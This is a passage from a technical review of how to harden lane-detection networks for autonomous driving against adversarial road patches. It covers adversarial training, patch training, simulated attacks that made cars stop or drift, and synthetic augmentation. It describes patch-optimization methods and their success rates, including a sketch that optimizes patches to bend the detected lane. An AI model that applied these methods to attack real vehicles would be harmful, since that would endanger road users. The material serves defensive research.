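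The bound was 8/255 in both training and testing. Bond and Lingg scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual range of 0 to 1. If the bound applies on that scale, it amounts to only about four gray levels out of 255. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps of 2/255, computed separately against each trained network, which makes it an adaptive, white-box attack.

They scored the segmentation with an F-measure that compares individual pixels, so it is not comparable with the TuSimple F-measure, which counts whole lines. They scored the separate lines with symmetric best Dice (SBD). The Dice score of two regions is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. SBD matches each predicted region to the true region that gives the highest Dice score and averages those scores. It then does the same starting from the true regions and takes the lower of the two averages.

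| Training method | Epochs | F-measure, clean | SBD, clean | F-measure, attacked | SBD, attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 7.28 h |
| FBF | 140 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 27.01 h |
| FBF + TRADES | 100 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 22.78 h |

The attack typically made the standard network label the whole image as one lane line. That output still gives an SBD of about 0.25, because the single region fits the true background almost perfectly and the three true lines hardly at all, for an average of about (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4. The standard network's SBD of 0.21 is therefore a complete failure. The FBF network kept 84% of its clean F-measure and 90% of its clean SBD.

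Bond and Lingg's abstract reports that the TRADES version had an SBD of 0.85 on clean images and an F-measure of 0.49 under attack. In the table, however, plain FBF scored 0.49 under attack and the TRADES version scored 0.48. A gap of 0.01 could easily be chance, because Bond and Lingg trained about 600 networks and tested the one from each method that did best on the 181 validation images. The clearer benefit of TRADES was training speed, as its best network needed 40 fewer epochs than the best FBF network.

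An epoch took about 5.5 minutes with standard training, 11.6 with FBF and 13.7 with TRADES added. FBF roughly doubled the time, as expected with two backward passes. The small increase for TRADES is puzzling, since each of its ten search steps needs another pass through at least one branch.

Adversarial training did not lower the scores on unaltered images, but this may depend on the unusual combination of a small dataset and a large network. Bond and Lingg think the altered images acted as extra training data. A smaller detector might do worse. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, low-capacity networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

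The scores under attack may also be too favorable, since Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) found in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that ordinary PGD is a weak test of segmentation networks. The attack was also designed to produce any increase in the training loss, whereas a road attacker would try to bend the detected lane to one side. Bond and Lingg did not connect the detector to a steering system, so it is unknown how far a car would drift with an F-measure of 0.49.

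### Random noise and larger bounds

PGD cannot rank networks that have had no adversarial training, because they all score close to zero. Bond and Lingg wanted a gentler measure and adapted randomized smoothing, a technique that tests a network on many noisy copies of an image. They call the property it measures probabilistic local equivalence, and compute it as follows:

1. Make 160 copies of a test image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each.
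2. Count the copies on which the network's SBD stays above 90% of its score on the original.
3. From this count, calculate *p*, a lower limit on the true pass rate that holds with 95% confidence.
4. If *p* exceeds one half, give the image a radius of *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the radius is zero.
5. Average the radii over all test images.

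In one example, the original image scored 0.674, so a noisy copy had to score at least 0.607. A copy with σ = 0.2 passed with 0.661, and one with σ = 0.3 failed with 0.573.

The radius *R* is the distance between two images, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. For any image closer than *R* to the original, at least half of its noisy copies would still pass. Both adversarially trained networks did better on this measure than the standard one, and the TRADES version did best.

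However, the score is a very weak guarantee. If all 160 copies pass, *p* is about 0.981 and *R* is about 0.21, the highest value possible with these settings. Changing each of the 2,764,800 values in a 1280 × 720 color image by 8/255 produces a total change with a length of about 52, so the attack in the results table would be far outside the guaranteed distance even with a perfect score.

Bond and Lingg also plotted performance under ten-step PGD as the bound increased. Beyond the training bound of 8/255, plain FBF performed slightly better than FBF with TRADES, the reverse of their ranking under random noise. In a similar plot by Mądry and colleagues for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the training bound.

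### Why this protection may not extend to road patches

A road patch makes large changes in one area and none elsewhere, so it lies outside the set 𝒮 that these networks trained on. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most four gray levels, two equally bright neighboring pixels of asphalt can end up at most eight levels apart. White paint may be 100 levels brighter than the asphalt beside it. Training within the bound therefore never includes a false edge as strong as that of a painted line or a dark stain.

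Training against small changes across the whole image might also partly protect against patches. A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes each of its pixels by 80 levels makes the same total change as shifting every pixel in the image by four levels. If the network responded linearly, making it less sensitive to one could also help against the other. But this training only limits the network's response close to the original image, and each pixel in the patch changes by 20 times as much as the pixels did in training.

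Bond and Lingg did not test a patch, so the evidence comes from image classification. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) took patches optimized against three other networks and pasted them onto test photographs. An FBF-trained classifier lost 15 points of accuracy, falling from 53.5% to 38.5%, while three classifiers with standard training lost between 20 and 28 points. The FBF classifier chose the attacker's intended class in only 0.3% of cases. This looks like modest protection, but the patches were not optimized against the FBF classifier, and it was less accurate than the other three even with the patch present.

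Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, ran the more demanding test of optimizing local attacks against the hardened networks themselves. In face recognition, the attacker could change only a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the image. Even so, the best hardened network fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about 20 points lower than the original network's. With stickers on stop signs, the best hardened network fell below 50%, and most of the others did little better than an unhardened one.

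Raising the bound to cover the larger pixel changes a patch makes did not work either. When Wu and colleagues trained face recognizers with a bound of 16 gray levels from the start, training made no progress. They could reach 32 by raising the bound in stages, but the resulting networks resisted the eyeglass frames less well than the best network trained at 8. On road signs, networks trained at 32 misclassified more than 90% of clean images.

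Wu and colleagues found that the same networks resisted faint changes across the whole image much better than they resisted the frames and stickers. They concluded that the training had not failed but had targeted the wrong kind of attack.

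## Training on optimized patches

Adversarial training can also use patches. The software covers one area of each training image with a pattern optimized against the current network, instead of changing every pixel slightly. Most measured results come from image classification and object detection, in which a network finds and names objects such as road signs. There is detailed evidence on attacks against unhardened lane detectors, but much less on defenses.

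### The min-max objective for a patch

For a patch attack, the objective of adversarial training becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{P,\,\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\, L\big(\theta,\; (1-m)\odot x + m\odot A(P,\ell,t),\; y\big)\Big]$$

As before, θ stands for the weights, *x* for the image, *y* for the label and *L* for the loss. The other symbols describe the patch:

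- *P* is the pattern. Each of its pixels can take any value from black to white.
- ℓ is the location of the patch.
- *t* is the view, meaning the size, angle, perspective and light in which the camera sees the patch.
- *A*(*P*, ℓ, *t*) is the patch as it appears in the image.
- *m* is the mask, which equals 1 at the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the patch replaces the image inside the mask and changes nothing outside it.

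*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) uses the same masking formula for attacks on many kinds of vision network.

The attacker chooses the patch's pattern and location but can't control the light or the camera's position, which keep changing once the patch is on the road. The formula therefore averages over these conditions, as in expectation over transformation. It also sets no limit on how much the attacker can change the pixels inside the mask.

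In this form, the attacker can make a different patch for every image. A universal patch has to work on all of them, which we can express by moving the maximum over *P* outside the average over images. This can only weaken the attack. Suppose patch A causes a loss of 3 on one image and 0 on another, and patch B does the reverse. An attacker who can switch patches achieves an average loss of 3, while one who has to pick a single patch achieves 1.5. A road patch falls between these two cases, since it must work on every frame as a car approaches but doesn't need to work on other roads.

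### Where to put the patch

A patch does more damage in some places than in others, but optimizing a full pattern at every possible location would be very slow. In their rectangular occlusion attack, Wu and colleagues choose the location before they optimize the pattern:

1. Slide a plain gray rectangle over the image and record the network's loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
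3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

Sliding the gray rectangle across a face photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in steps of five pixels takes up to 1,936 forward passes. A shortcut computes the gradient of the loss once, adds up its squared values inside the rectangle at each possible position, and tries only the 30 positions with the largest sums.

Wu and colleagues used this attack to train a road-sign classifier, with rectangles covering about 5% of the image. They then tested it on 40 stop signs with the sticker attack, which spreads several small rectangles over the sign. After 1,000 attack steps, the original network recognized 25% of the signs and the patch-trained network recognized 90.5%. The best network trained against small changes across the whole image recognized 42.5%. But patch training lowered accuracy on unattacked signs of all kinds from 98.7% to 92.5%. With the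 gradient shortcut, the patch-trained network recognized 84% of the attacked signs and 95.8% of the unattacked ones.

The protection carried over to the stickers, even though their layout differed from that of the training rectangles, but it did not extend to much larger patches. A face recognizer trained on rectangles covering 10% of the image was 97.8% accurate against a patch of that size, 81.2% against one twice as large, and 24.2% against one covering a quarter of the image. This matters for lane detectors because the most effective dirty road patches are also the largest.

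In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) adjust the patch's location while optimizing its pattern. After each gradient step, they test moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and make the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises the loss, they leave the patch in place.

The experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR10 and on small pictures of German road signs. The patches covered 6.25% of the image and stayed out of the middle so that they could not hide the object. The attack was white-box and adaptive, and it searched for the best patch location, with 33 attempts per image. In the table below, an error is an image that the network misclassified.

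| Patches in training | CIFAR10 error, clean | CIFAR10 error, attacked | Road-sign error, clean | Road-sign error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random pattern, random place | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimized, fixed place | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimized, random place | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimized, searched place | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

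On CIFAR10, training on random patterns, a form of augmentation, gave almost no protection against patch attacks. It helped a little on road signs, but training on optimized patches at random places helped far more. When the training patch was always near the same corner, the road-sign network resisted patches there, with an error of 3.0%, but hardly anywhere else.

Searching for a patch's location uses computation that could go into optimizing its pattern. When Rao and colleagues limited each training attack to 50 forward passes, random placement led to an error of 35.7% on CIFAR10 and the four-way search to 56.5%, because the search left only ten gradient steps for the pattern. On road signs, under the same limit, the best method was a search that tried one random direction per step, which took less computation. A lane detector may need less searching than a classifier, since a road patch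 moves through the image as the car approaches.

### Optimization steps in training and testing

More attack steps in training do not always produce a stronger network. Wu and colleagues trained versions of their road-sign classifier with 7, 20, 30 and 50 PGD steps. Against the sticker attack, these versions recognized 85%, 79%, 90.5% and 88.5% of the stop signs, respectively. The test had only 40 signs, each worth 2.5 points, so much of this variation could be chance.

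The number of steps in the test attack had a clearer effect. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on randomly placed patches optimized for 25 steps, then attacked it with patches optimized for different numbers of steps. Its error was 16.7% at 25 steps, 18.1% at 100 and 57.2% at 1,000. A test limited to 100 steps would have underestimated its error at 1,000 steps by more than two-thirds.

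### Shared patches

An attacker can spend thousands of steps on one patch, but repeating this for every training image would take far too long. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, instead keep a store of patches and improve them throughout training. Their image classifier used a store of 1,000, and each training step worked as follows:

1. Try five randomly chosen patches from the store on the image, and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
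2. Improve this patch with five gradient steps against the current network.
3. Train the network on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the improved one.

If a pixel has a value of 0.40 in the stored patch and 0.80 after the five gradient steps, its new stored value is 0.50. This partial update lets the stored patches adapt as the network changes without overfitting to a single image. Each stored patch also has its own target class and step size, which helps keep the patches from all becoming the same pattern.

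The classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 × 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with patches covering 14% of the image. Metzen and colleagues then optimized universal patches against each network for 2,500 steps, starting some from random pixels and others from pieces of real photographs. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy across four types of attack.

| Patches in training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, photo start | Accuracy, worst attack |
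|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| New patch per image, 5 steps | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| One shared patch, 1 step | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 shared patches, 5 steps | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

The network trained on a single shared patch looks fairly robust when the attack starts from random pixels, but its accuracy collapses when the attack starts from a photograph, because it had learned to resist only one family of patterns. Training on a new patch for each image gave even worse results here, although it worked for Rao and colleagues. They used 25 optimization steps rather than five, which may explain the difference, but their images and patches were also smaller.

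### Patches from a generator

*Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) replaces the step-by-step search with a second network, called a generator. It takes random numbers and a target class and produces a patch in less than a second, whereas ordinary optimization can take several minutes. The generator first trains alone against the unchanged classifier until its patches succeed about 80% of the time. The two networks then train alternately, so the generator keeps learning to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier.

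They tested the result on ImageNet photographs with two established patch attacks not used in training. The table shows a VGG-19 classifier's accuracy under one of these attacks. "Old patches" are static attacks, and "new patches" are adaptive ones.

| Patch size | Original network | Hardened network, old patches | Hardened network, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
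| 25% of the image | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |

With the larger patch, the hardened network's accuracy is more than three times as high in the static test as in the adaptive test. The gap is even wider for how often the network chose the attacker's target class, which was 3.1% of the time with old patches and 38.5% with new ones. The original network did so 99.0% of the time, so the training provided real protection even against new patches.

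Gittings and colleagues also took 126 photographs of a printed patch on or near various objects. They report that the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 6.6%, but these percentages exclude photographs in which the network predicted neither the correct class nor the attacker's. Across all 126 photographs, the original network predicted the attacker's class in 67% and the correct class in 7%. The hardened network predicted the attacker's class in 4% and the correct class in 56%, so it was still wrong in 44%. Some of those errors may be unrelated to the patch, since not all of the objects were easy to recognize. Even on clean ImageNet photographs, the original VGG-19 was right only 69% of the time.

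### Results on traffic lights and road signs

Object detection is closer to lane detection than classification is, because the network has to locate things in a full street scene. Metzen and colleagues trained a traffic-light detector with stored patches that covered 0.45% of the image. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses lights or reports ones that do not exist. A universal patch reduced the ordinary detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09. The best hardened detector also scored 0.41 on clean images, and it scored 0.38 under an adaptive attack.

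When attacks on the hardened detectors succeeded, the patches often looked like traffic lights, and the detectors reported lights that were not there. An attacker who optimizes a patch against a hardened lane detector might similarly produce one that looks like a lane line. The defense would then have to handle false markings as well as dirt.

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a more realistic test from 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, their software fits the patch to the sign's perspective and then adjusts the patch's lighting. It changes each pixel value *P* to α*P* + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a white pixel (1.0) becomes gray (0.6), as it might on a sign in shade.

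The defense is a simple form of patch training. It optimizes a separate patch for each sign, placed at a random location, using five PGD steps that start from the patch saved in the previous epoch. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed. For each detector, the attacker optimized one patch design per type of sign and applied it as two 10 × 20 inch stickers.

| Detector | Original, no patch | Original, patched | Hardened, no patch | Hardened, patched |
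|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 72.8% | 21.0% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 62.8% | 9.4% | 3.6% |

The same training helped Faster R-CNN a great deal and YOLOF much less. DINO missed fewer signs with the patches than without them, and Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to certain patches. In a version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign, they optimized a separate 10 × 10 inch patch for each individual sign. This raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% on the hardened Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% on the hardened DINO. They call these detectors' robustness surprising and recommend more research before anyone relies on it.

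The effect of this training on clean accuracy is unclear. Hingun and colleagues report a loss of about 5 points of mAP in their conclusion, but their main results show no loss for any of the three detectors.

Without the adjustment for realistic lighting, the patches were more effective, and YOLOF's mAP under attack fell by a further 17 points. Changing the perspective had a smaller effect. This suggests that training images with road patches should show each patch as bright as it would look on that road at that time of day.

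*IPG* (2025) introduces a faster way to generate varied training patches and reports that training on them makes object detectors more robust. *PBCAT* (2025) also uses patch-based adversarial training for object detectors and aims to defend against several kinds of physical attack. Much of the field instead tries to find the patch in the image. Most of the defenses compared in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) do this, for example by segmenting the patch or looking for typical features of patches, without making the network itself more resistant.

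### A training loop for a lane detector

These methods need some changes before they can train a lane detector. The label must still mark the true lanes, so a patched image keeps the clean image's lane points or lane pixels. If the patch covers a line, the software can redraw the line on top, as Sato and colleagues did in their attack. It could also leave the line hidden and keep the label, which would fit CULane, where labels already include lines hidden behind vehicles.

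Developers also have to decide how many clean images to include. Rao and colleagues used half clean and half patched images in every batch. Gittings and colleagues added a third group, clean images of the classes that the patches imitate, to keep the classifier from avoiding those classes. A lane detector could similarly learn to ignore worn paint on repaired asphalt because it resembles a patch, so the clean images should include such roads. Clean images are not always necessary, though, as Metzen and colleagues trained only on patched images and their classifier's clean accuracy still rose.

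The sketch below combines the stored patches of Metzen and colleagues with the road geometry and color limits of the dirty road patch. None of the studies above tested this combination.

```
store = road patterns, half aimed left and half aimed right

for each training image x with lane labels y:
    S    = random pattern from the store
    P    = copy of S
    view = random place on the road, angle and light

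    repeat 5 times:
        x2 = x with P lying flat on the road, seen from view
        x2 = x2 with the covered lane lines redrawn
        g  = gradient of the path's bend toward P's side,
             with respect to P
        P  = P + step * sign(g)
        P  = P limited to grays darker than the lane lines

    x2 = x with the final P, covered lane lines redrawn
    S  = 0.75 * S + 0.25 * P
    update the weights on LOSS(x, y) + LOSS(x2, y)
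```

The attack optimizes the patch to bend the predicted path to one side, while the network trains on its ordinary loss with the true labels. That loss also penalizes the detector for reporting no lanes when a patch is present. The sketch treats each image separately, so it does not reproduce the sequence of views that a car's camera would record as the car drifts.

### What a 40-step search would cost

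As in other PGD training, each weight update takes *K* + 1 passes through the network when the patch search has *K* steps. Metzen and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet classifier took about two days to train on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours without patches.

The General Motors timings allow an estimate for a lane detector. One added gradient step lengthened an epoch from 5.5 to 11.6 minutes, or by 6.1 minutes. With a 40-step patch search, an epoch would take

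$$5.5 + 40 \times 6.1 = 249.5 \text{ minutes},$$

or a little over four hours. The *K* + 1 rule gives a similar figure, 41 × 5.5 = 225.5 minutes. Over 140 epochs, the length of the best FBF run in that study, the 40-step search would take about 24 days on the same hardware. With five steps from stored patches, an epoch would take 36 minutes and the whole run about three and a half days.

These estimates leave out the time to render the patch and any search for its location. They also assume one view per step. If each step had to compute gradients over 20 frames of a simulated drive, a 40-step search would take about 81 hours per epoch. Stored patches or a generator are therefore much more practical for lane detectors than a new search for every image. Starting from a trained network would also save time. Gittings and colleagues did this and hardened each classifier in two to three hours.

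### Patch attacks on unhardened lane detectors

To judge whether patch training helps a lane detector, we need to know how often the same attack succeeds without it. *Highway Hijackers*, by Blazevic, Toch and Basic, provides this baseline for four networks pretrained on CULane: ResNet-50, ERFNet, RESA and SCNN. Each network steered a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive at a target speed of 100 kilometers per hour.

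Blazevic and colleagues adapted Robust DPatch, an attack originally developed for object detectors. Sharma and colleagues explain that the first DPatch could produce pixel values that no real image can contain. Later work corrected this so that the attack would also work on physical scenes. Blazevic and colleagues changed the goal from hiding objects to producing a false map of the lanes that would make the car steer right. They ran up to 500 rounds of optimization on a single camera frame.

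In one variant, the patch was inserted directly into the camera image and stayed in the same position throughout the drive. In the other, a patch was optimized for one moment of a recorded drive without an attack, and the drive was then repeated with the patch rendered on the road. Only the second variant resembles a real road patch.

An attack counted as successful if the car left the road or if the software found too few lane lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps. The car brakes when the software finds no lines. The deviations in the table are for the rendered patch.

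| Network | Success, patch in camera image | Success, patch on road | Deviation, no attack | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 98.33% | 0.20 m | 0.00 m |
| ERFNet | 98.96% | 20.69% | 0.05 m | 2.71 m |
| RESA | 100.00% | 66.66% | 0.22 m | 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 100.00% | 47.50% | 0.01 m | 0.06 m |

Every successful attack on ResNet-50 and SCNN ended with the car stopped near the middle of its lane. The 98.33% for ResNet-50 is therefore a rate of stops, not lane departures. Stopping on a highway is also dangerous, but these attacks would look harmless in a study that measured only sideways deviation. Hardening could even replace stops with lane departures, if a network that used to miss the lanes under attack learned to report them in the wrong place.

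The attack's low success rate against ERFNet on the road is weak evidence that the network is robust, because it failed almost every time when the patch was placed directly in the camera image. The rendered patch was optimized for only one frame, and Sato and colleagues had already found that such patches lose much of their effect as the car moves. A patch optimized over the whole approach might succeed more often.

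The sample was also smaller than the 100 scenarios the researchers set up, because they excluded those in which the car failed without a patch. With at most 100 scenarios, a rate of 98.33% must mean 59 successes out of 60. The CULane networks evidently had trouble with simulated roads even without an attack.

### Defenses tested on lane detectors

Blazevic and colleagues were doubtful about adversarial training and suggested training with Gaussian noise instead. *Securing the Lane* (2025), also from Graz University of Technology, compares adversarial training, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur on the same four networks in MetaDrive. Its abstract reports that adversarial training and noise significantly reduced attack success rates without lowering accuracy, and that blur did not work well.

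This is the most direct evidence here that adversarial training can protect a lane detector from patches. However, the abstract gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much the training helped or whether it helped all four networks similarly. It is also unclear whether the researchers added the noise to the training images or to the camera frames during the drive. Noise in training would be augmentation, while noise during the drive would be one of the input filters that failed against the dirty road patch.

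It is also unclear from the abstract whether the researchers optimized new patches against the hardened networks. If they reused patches optimized against the original networks, the change in weights alone could explain part of the improvement. They could check this by training a copy of each original network for the same length of time on ordinary images and testing the old patches on it. If the attack success rate fell by the same amount, the improvement could not be attributed to adversarial training.

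Researchers at Beihang University combine training with other defenses in *A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration* (2026). Their system first cleans the image block by block, using weights based on which features matter most for finding lanes. Training uses adversarial examples that follow local gradients and gives different weights to different lighting and road conditions. On CULane, the full system improved detection accuracy by 27.3% on average over undefended networks. In difficult conditions such as crowded roads or low light, its F-score was up to 34% higher than that of single defenses.

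The abstract does not separate the effect of training from that of cleaning the image, so the 27.3% cannot be credited to adversarial training alone. The figure could also be either a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If accuracy started at 40%, the first would raise it to about 51% and the second to about 67%. The abstract does not identify the attacks or give the accuracy on clean images, and "local" adversarial examples are not necessarily patches that could exist on a road. It does not mention attacks re-optimized against the complete system, including the cleaning step, or any test in which the detector steers a car.

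## Augmentation with synthetic dirt, shadows and occlusions

Adding synthetic stains, shadows or obstacles to training images takes little computation because it skips the slowest part of adversarial training, the search for a harmful pattern. This augmentation can help a lane detector on dirty or crowded roads. It is less certain to help against an optimized patch, because the added patterns are not designed to mislead the network.

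### Adding a stain, shadow or vehicle to a road image

A stain or an asphalt repair lies flat on the road, so the software has to draw it as the camera would see it from that distance. On a flat road, a homography does this. It is a 3 × 3 matrix that converts positions on the road to positions in the image. For a level camera, it reduces to

$$u = u_0 + \frac{fX}{d}, \qquad v = v_0 + \frac{fh}{d}$$

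Here *X* is a point's sideways position on the road, *d* is its distance ahead, and *u* and *v* are its column and row in the image. The camera has a focal length of *f* pixels and sits at height *h*, and (*u*₀, *v*₀) is the point on the horizon straight ahead.

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels mounted 1.2 meters above the road, a stain one meter wide and two meters long that starts 10 meters ahead is 100 pixels wide at its near edge and 20 pixels tall. If it starts 20 meters ahead, it is 50 pixels wide but only about 5 pixels tall. Software that only shrank the picture of the stain, without flattening it, would make it look like a sign standing on the road.

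The next step blends the stain into the photograph:

$$I' = \alpha\, s\, S + (1-\alpha)\, I$$

*I* is the original pixel, *S* is the stain's pixel, and α is the stain's opacity, from 0 to 1. The factor *s* matches the stain to the light on that stretch of road. Suppose the stain has a value of 60 in full daylight but lies in shade that halves its brightness (*s* = 0.5), on asphalt with a value of 50. With an opacity of 0.8, the new pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 34. The opacity should fall gradually toward the edge of the stain. Otherwise, the network may learn to recognize the sharp outline of a pasted image, which real dirt does not have.

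A shadow needs no texture because it only darkens what is already there. A shadow with an opacity of 0.4 lowers the brightness of white paint from 220 to 132 and of asphalt from 100 to 60, so the paint is still 2.2 times as bright as the road. A vehicle stands upright, so the software scales it by distance without flattening it. The software pastes the vehicle last so that it covers any stains and shadows behind it.

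### Labels for hidden lines

The software must also set the label where a stain or vehicle hides a lane line. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 dark stains to the training images, each covering five meters of a lane line, and deletes the label under each stain. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a line equals the share of similar-looking cases that have a line in the label. Here that share is zero, so the network learns to predict no lane line wherever the road is dark and dirty.

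If the developer keeps all the labels but still places every stain on a line, 100% of the stains cover a labelled line, and the network can lower its loss by reporting a line wherever it detects a stain. It may then report a false line on a patch of repaired asphalt in the middle of a lane.

A better rule is to keep the labels and place as many stains on bare asphalt as on lane lines. The network then can't use a stain to predict whether a line lies underneath, and has to rely on the paint before and after it. This is consistent with CULane, which also labels hidden lines. If a stain or vehicle hides a line completely and nothing nearby shows where it runs, the developer can leave those pixels out of the loss.

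The added texture can also contain markings of its own. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (Lian, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to fill in road hidden by the recording car's hood. Stable Diffusion often produced false lane markings, even though "lane markings" was on its list of things to avoid. Without labels, such markings would teach a detector to ignore real paint. A simpler inpainting model, LaMa, rarely had this problem.

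### Random erasing and pasted vehicles

Random erasing replaces a rectangle of the training image with random pixel values, so the network has to rely on the rest of the picture. A close relative, cutout, fills the erased area with zeros. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Data Augmentation Based on Imitating Real Scene for Lane Line Detection*, adapted the idea to roads with three kinds of alteration:

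- **Boxes** stand in for vehicles and pedestrians. The software places them in the lower middle of the image, makes distant ones smaller, and takes their colors and proportions from statistics on real vehicles. Each image has a 20% chance of receiving them.
- **Shadows** are translucent black polygons that start near the sides of the road. Each image has a 40% chance of being eligible, but the software skips images that already contain a lot of shadow.
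- **Glare** consists of bright ellipses near the far end of the road. The added brightness is *V* = *strength* × (1 − *d*/*r*), where *d* is the distance from the center and *r* is the longer axis. At a strength of 300, a pixel halfway out gains 150 gray levels, up to the maximum of 255. The chance is 30%.

The software chooses new images and shapes in every epoch and leaves the lane labels unchanged. It only scales the shadows according to how high they appear in the image, rather than projecting them onto the ground plane.

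Wang and colleagues trained a detector with a ResNet-18 backbone on CULane. The table shows the detector's F-measure in percent for four of the dataset's difficult categories and for the whole test set.

| Added in training | Crowded | Shadow | Dazzling light | Curve | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7 | 71.8 | 69.8 | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| Shadows | 74.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 76.3 |
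| Glare | 74.4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 76.2 |
| Boxes | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.6 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| All three | 74.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 76.5 |

The overall gain is half a point. Synthetic shadows improved the score on shadowed roads by only 0.1 points, less than the boxes did. The boxes were meant to imitate crowded roads, but they lowered the score there by 0.9 points. Differences this small may be due to chance variation between training runs.

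Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score on crowded roads to missing labels in the test images. In their examples, the detector found hidden lines that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring software counted these as errors. However, the boxes also reduced false lines at crossroads from 1,568 to 1,263, which could mean that the detector had become less likely to report lines at all. The F-measure alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it combines missed and false lines. The study covers ordinary occlusion and bad light and does not include attacks on the detector.

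General-purpose augmentation did no better. The same detector scored 75.8 with RandAugment, which applies random image operations, and 75.9 with a method that adjusts brightness and color, compared with 76.0 without either.

### Masked pre-training

Hiding parts of the image can also help before a network has seen any lane labels. Li and Dong (2023), in *Robust Lane Detection through Self Pre-training with Masked Sequential Autoencoders*, used this procedure:

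1. Take five consecutive frames of 256 × 128 pixels and divide each into 128 squares.
2. Hide a random half of the squares in every frame.
3. Train the network to reconstruct the complete fifth frame, using the squared error of its pixels as the loss.
4. Replace the output layer and train the network to find lanes in complete frames.

The target in the third step is the original photograph, so nobody has to decide how to label a hidden line. The network has to fill in each missing square using the surrounding road and the earlier frames, which may have shown the same spot. Li and Dong also tried hiding 25% and 75% of the squares, but 50% gave the best balance.

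They tested the method on tvtLANE, an extended version of TuSimple. On ordinary roads, pre-training raised the pixel-level F-measure from 0.904 to 0.910 for one network and from 0.918 to 0.921 for another, which includes SCNN's layers. In the first network, precision rose from 0.857 to 0.882 while recall fell from 0.958 to 0.940, so it reported fewer false lane pixels but missed more real ones. Some of the paper's larger improvements come from combining pre-training with a new loss function.

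This study also concerns ordinary occlusion rather than attacks. Dirt remained difficult for a third network, trained with both the masking and the new loss. Its precision was 0.86 in an occluded test scene but only 0.62 in one that was both dirty and occluded. Learning to fill the gaps left by blank squares does not necessarily teach a network to ignore the false information that an optimized patch adds.

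### Adapting to a new camera position

Lian and colleagues achieved the largest gains, but their study addresses camera viewpoint rather than attacks. They wanted to find lane markings with a camera mounted on a car door and pointed at the wheels, whereas CULane's images come from a forward-facing camera. Their software crops each CULane image and warps it with a homography to imitate the new view. It applies the same transformation to the lane labels, fills in the road hidden by the recording car's hood and pastes in the body of the new car.

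The test set was 1,081 images from a single daytime drive. SCNN had an F1 score of 0.269 on them after training on ordinary CULane images, and 0.687 after training on 2,200 altered images. UFLDv2, a newer version of UltraFast, scored 0.488 after training on cropped CULane images and 0.651 with the altered images added. But SCNN reached only 0.278 when Lian and colleagues trained it on both CULane and altered images, because it then missed most of the lines.

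Augmentation can evidently help a great deal when the developer knows the test conditions and can reproduce them. But an attacker who optimizes a patch chooses the pattern after training and can look for one that the training images did not cover.

### Attention Area Mixing

Instead of inventing shadows and stains, a developer can collect pieces of real or simulated scenes that have already confused the detector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, call their version of this Attention Area Mixing. It starts with a map of the image regions that most influence the network. In the usual notation for such maps,

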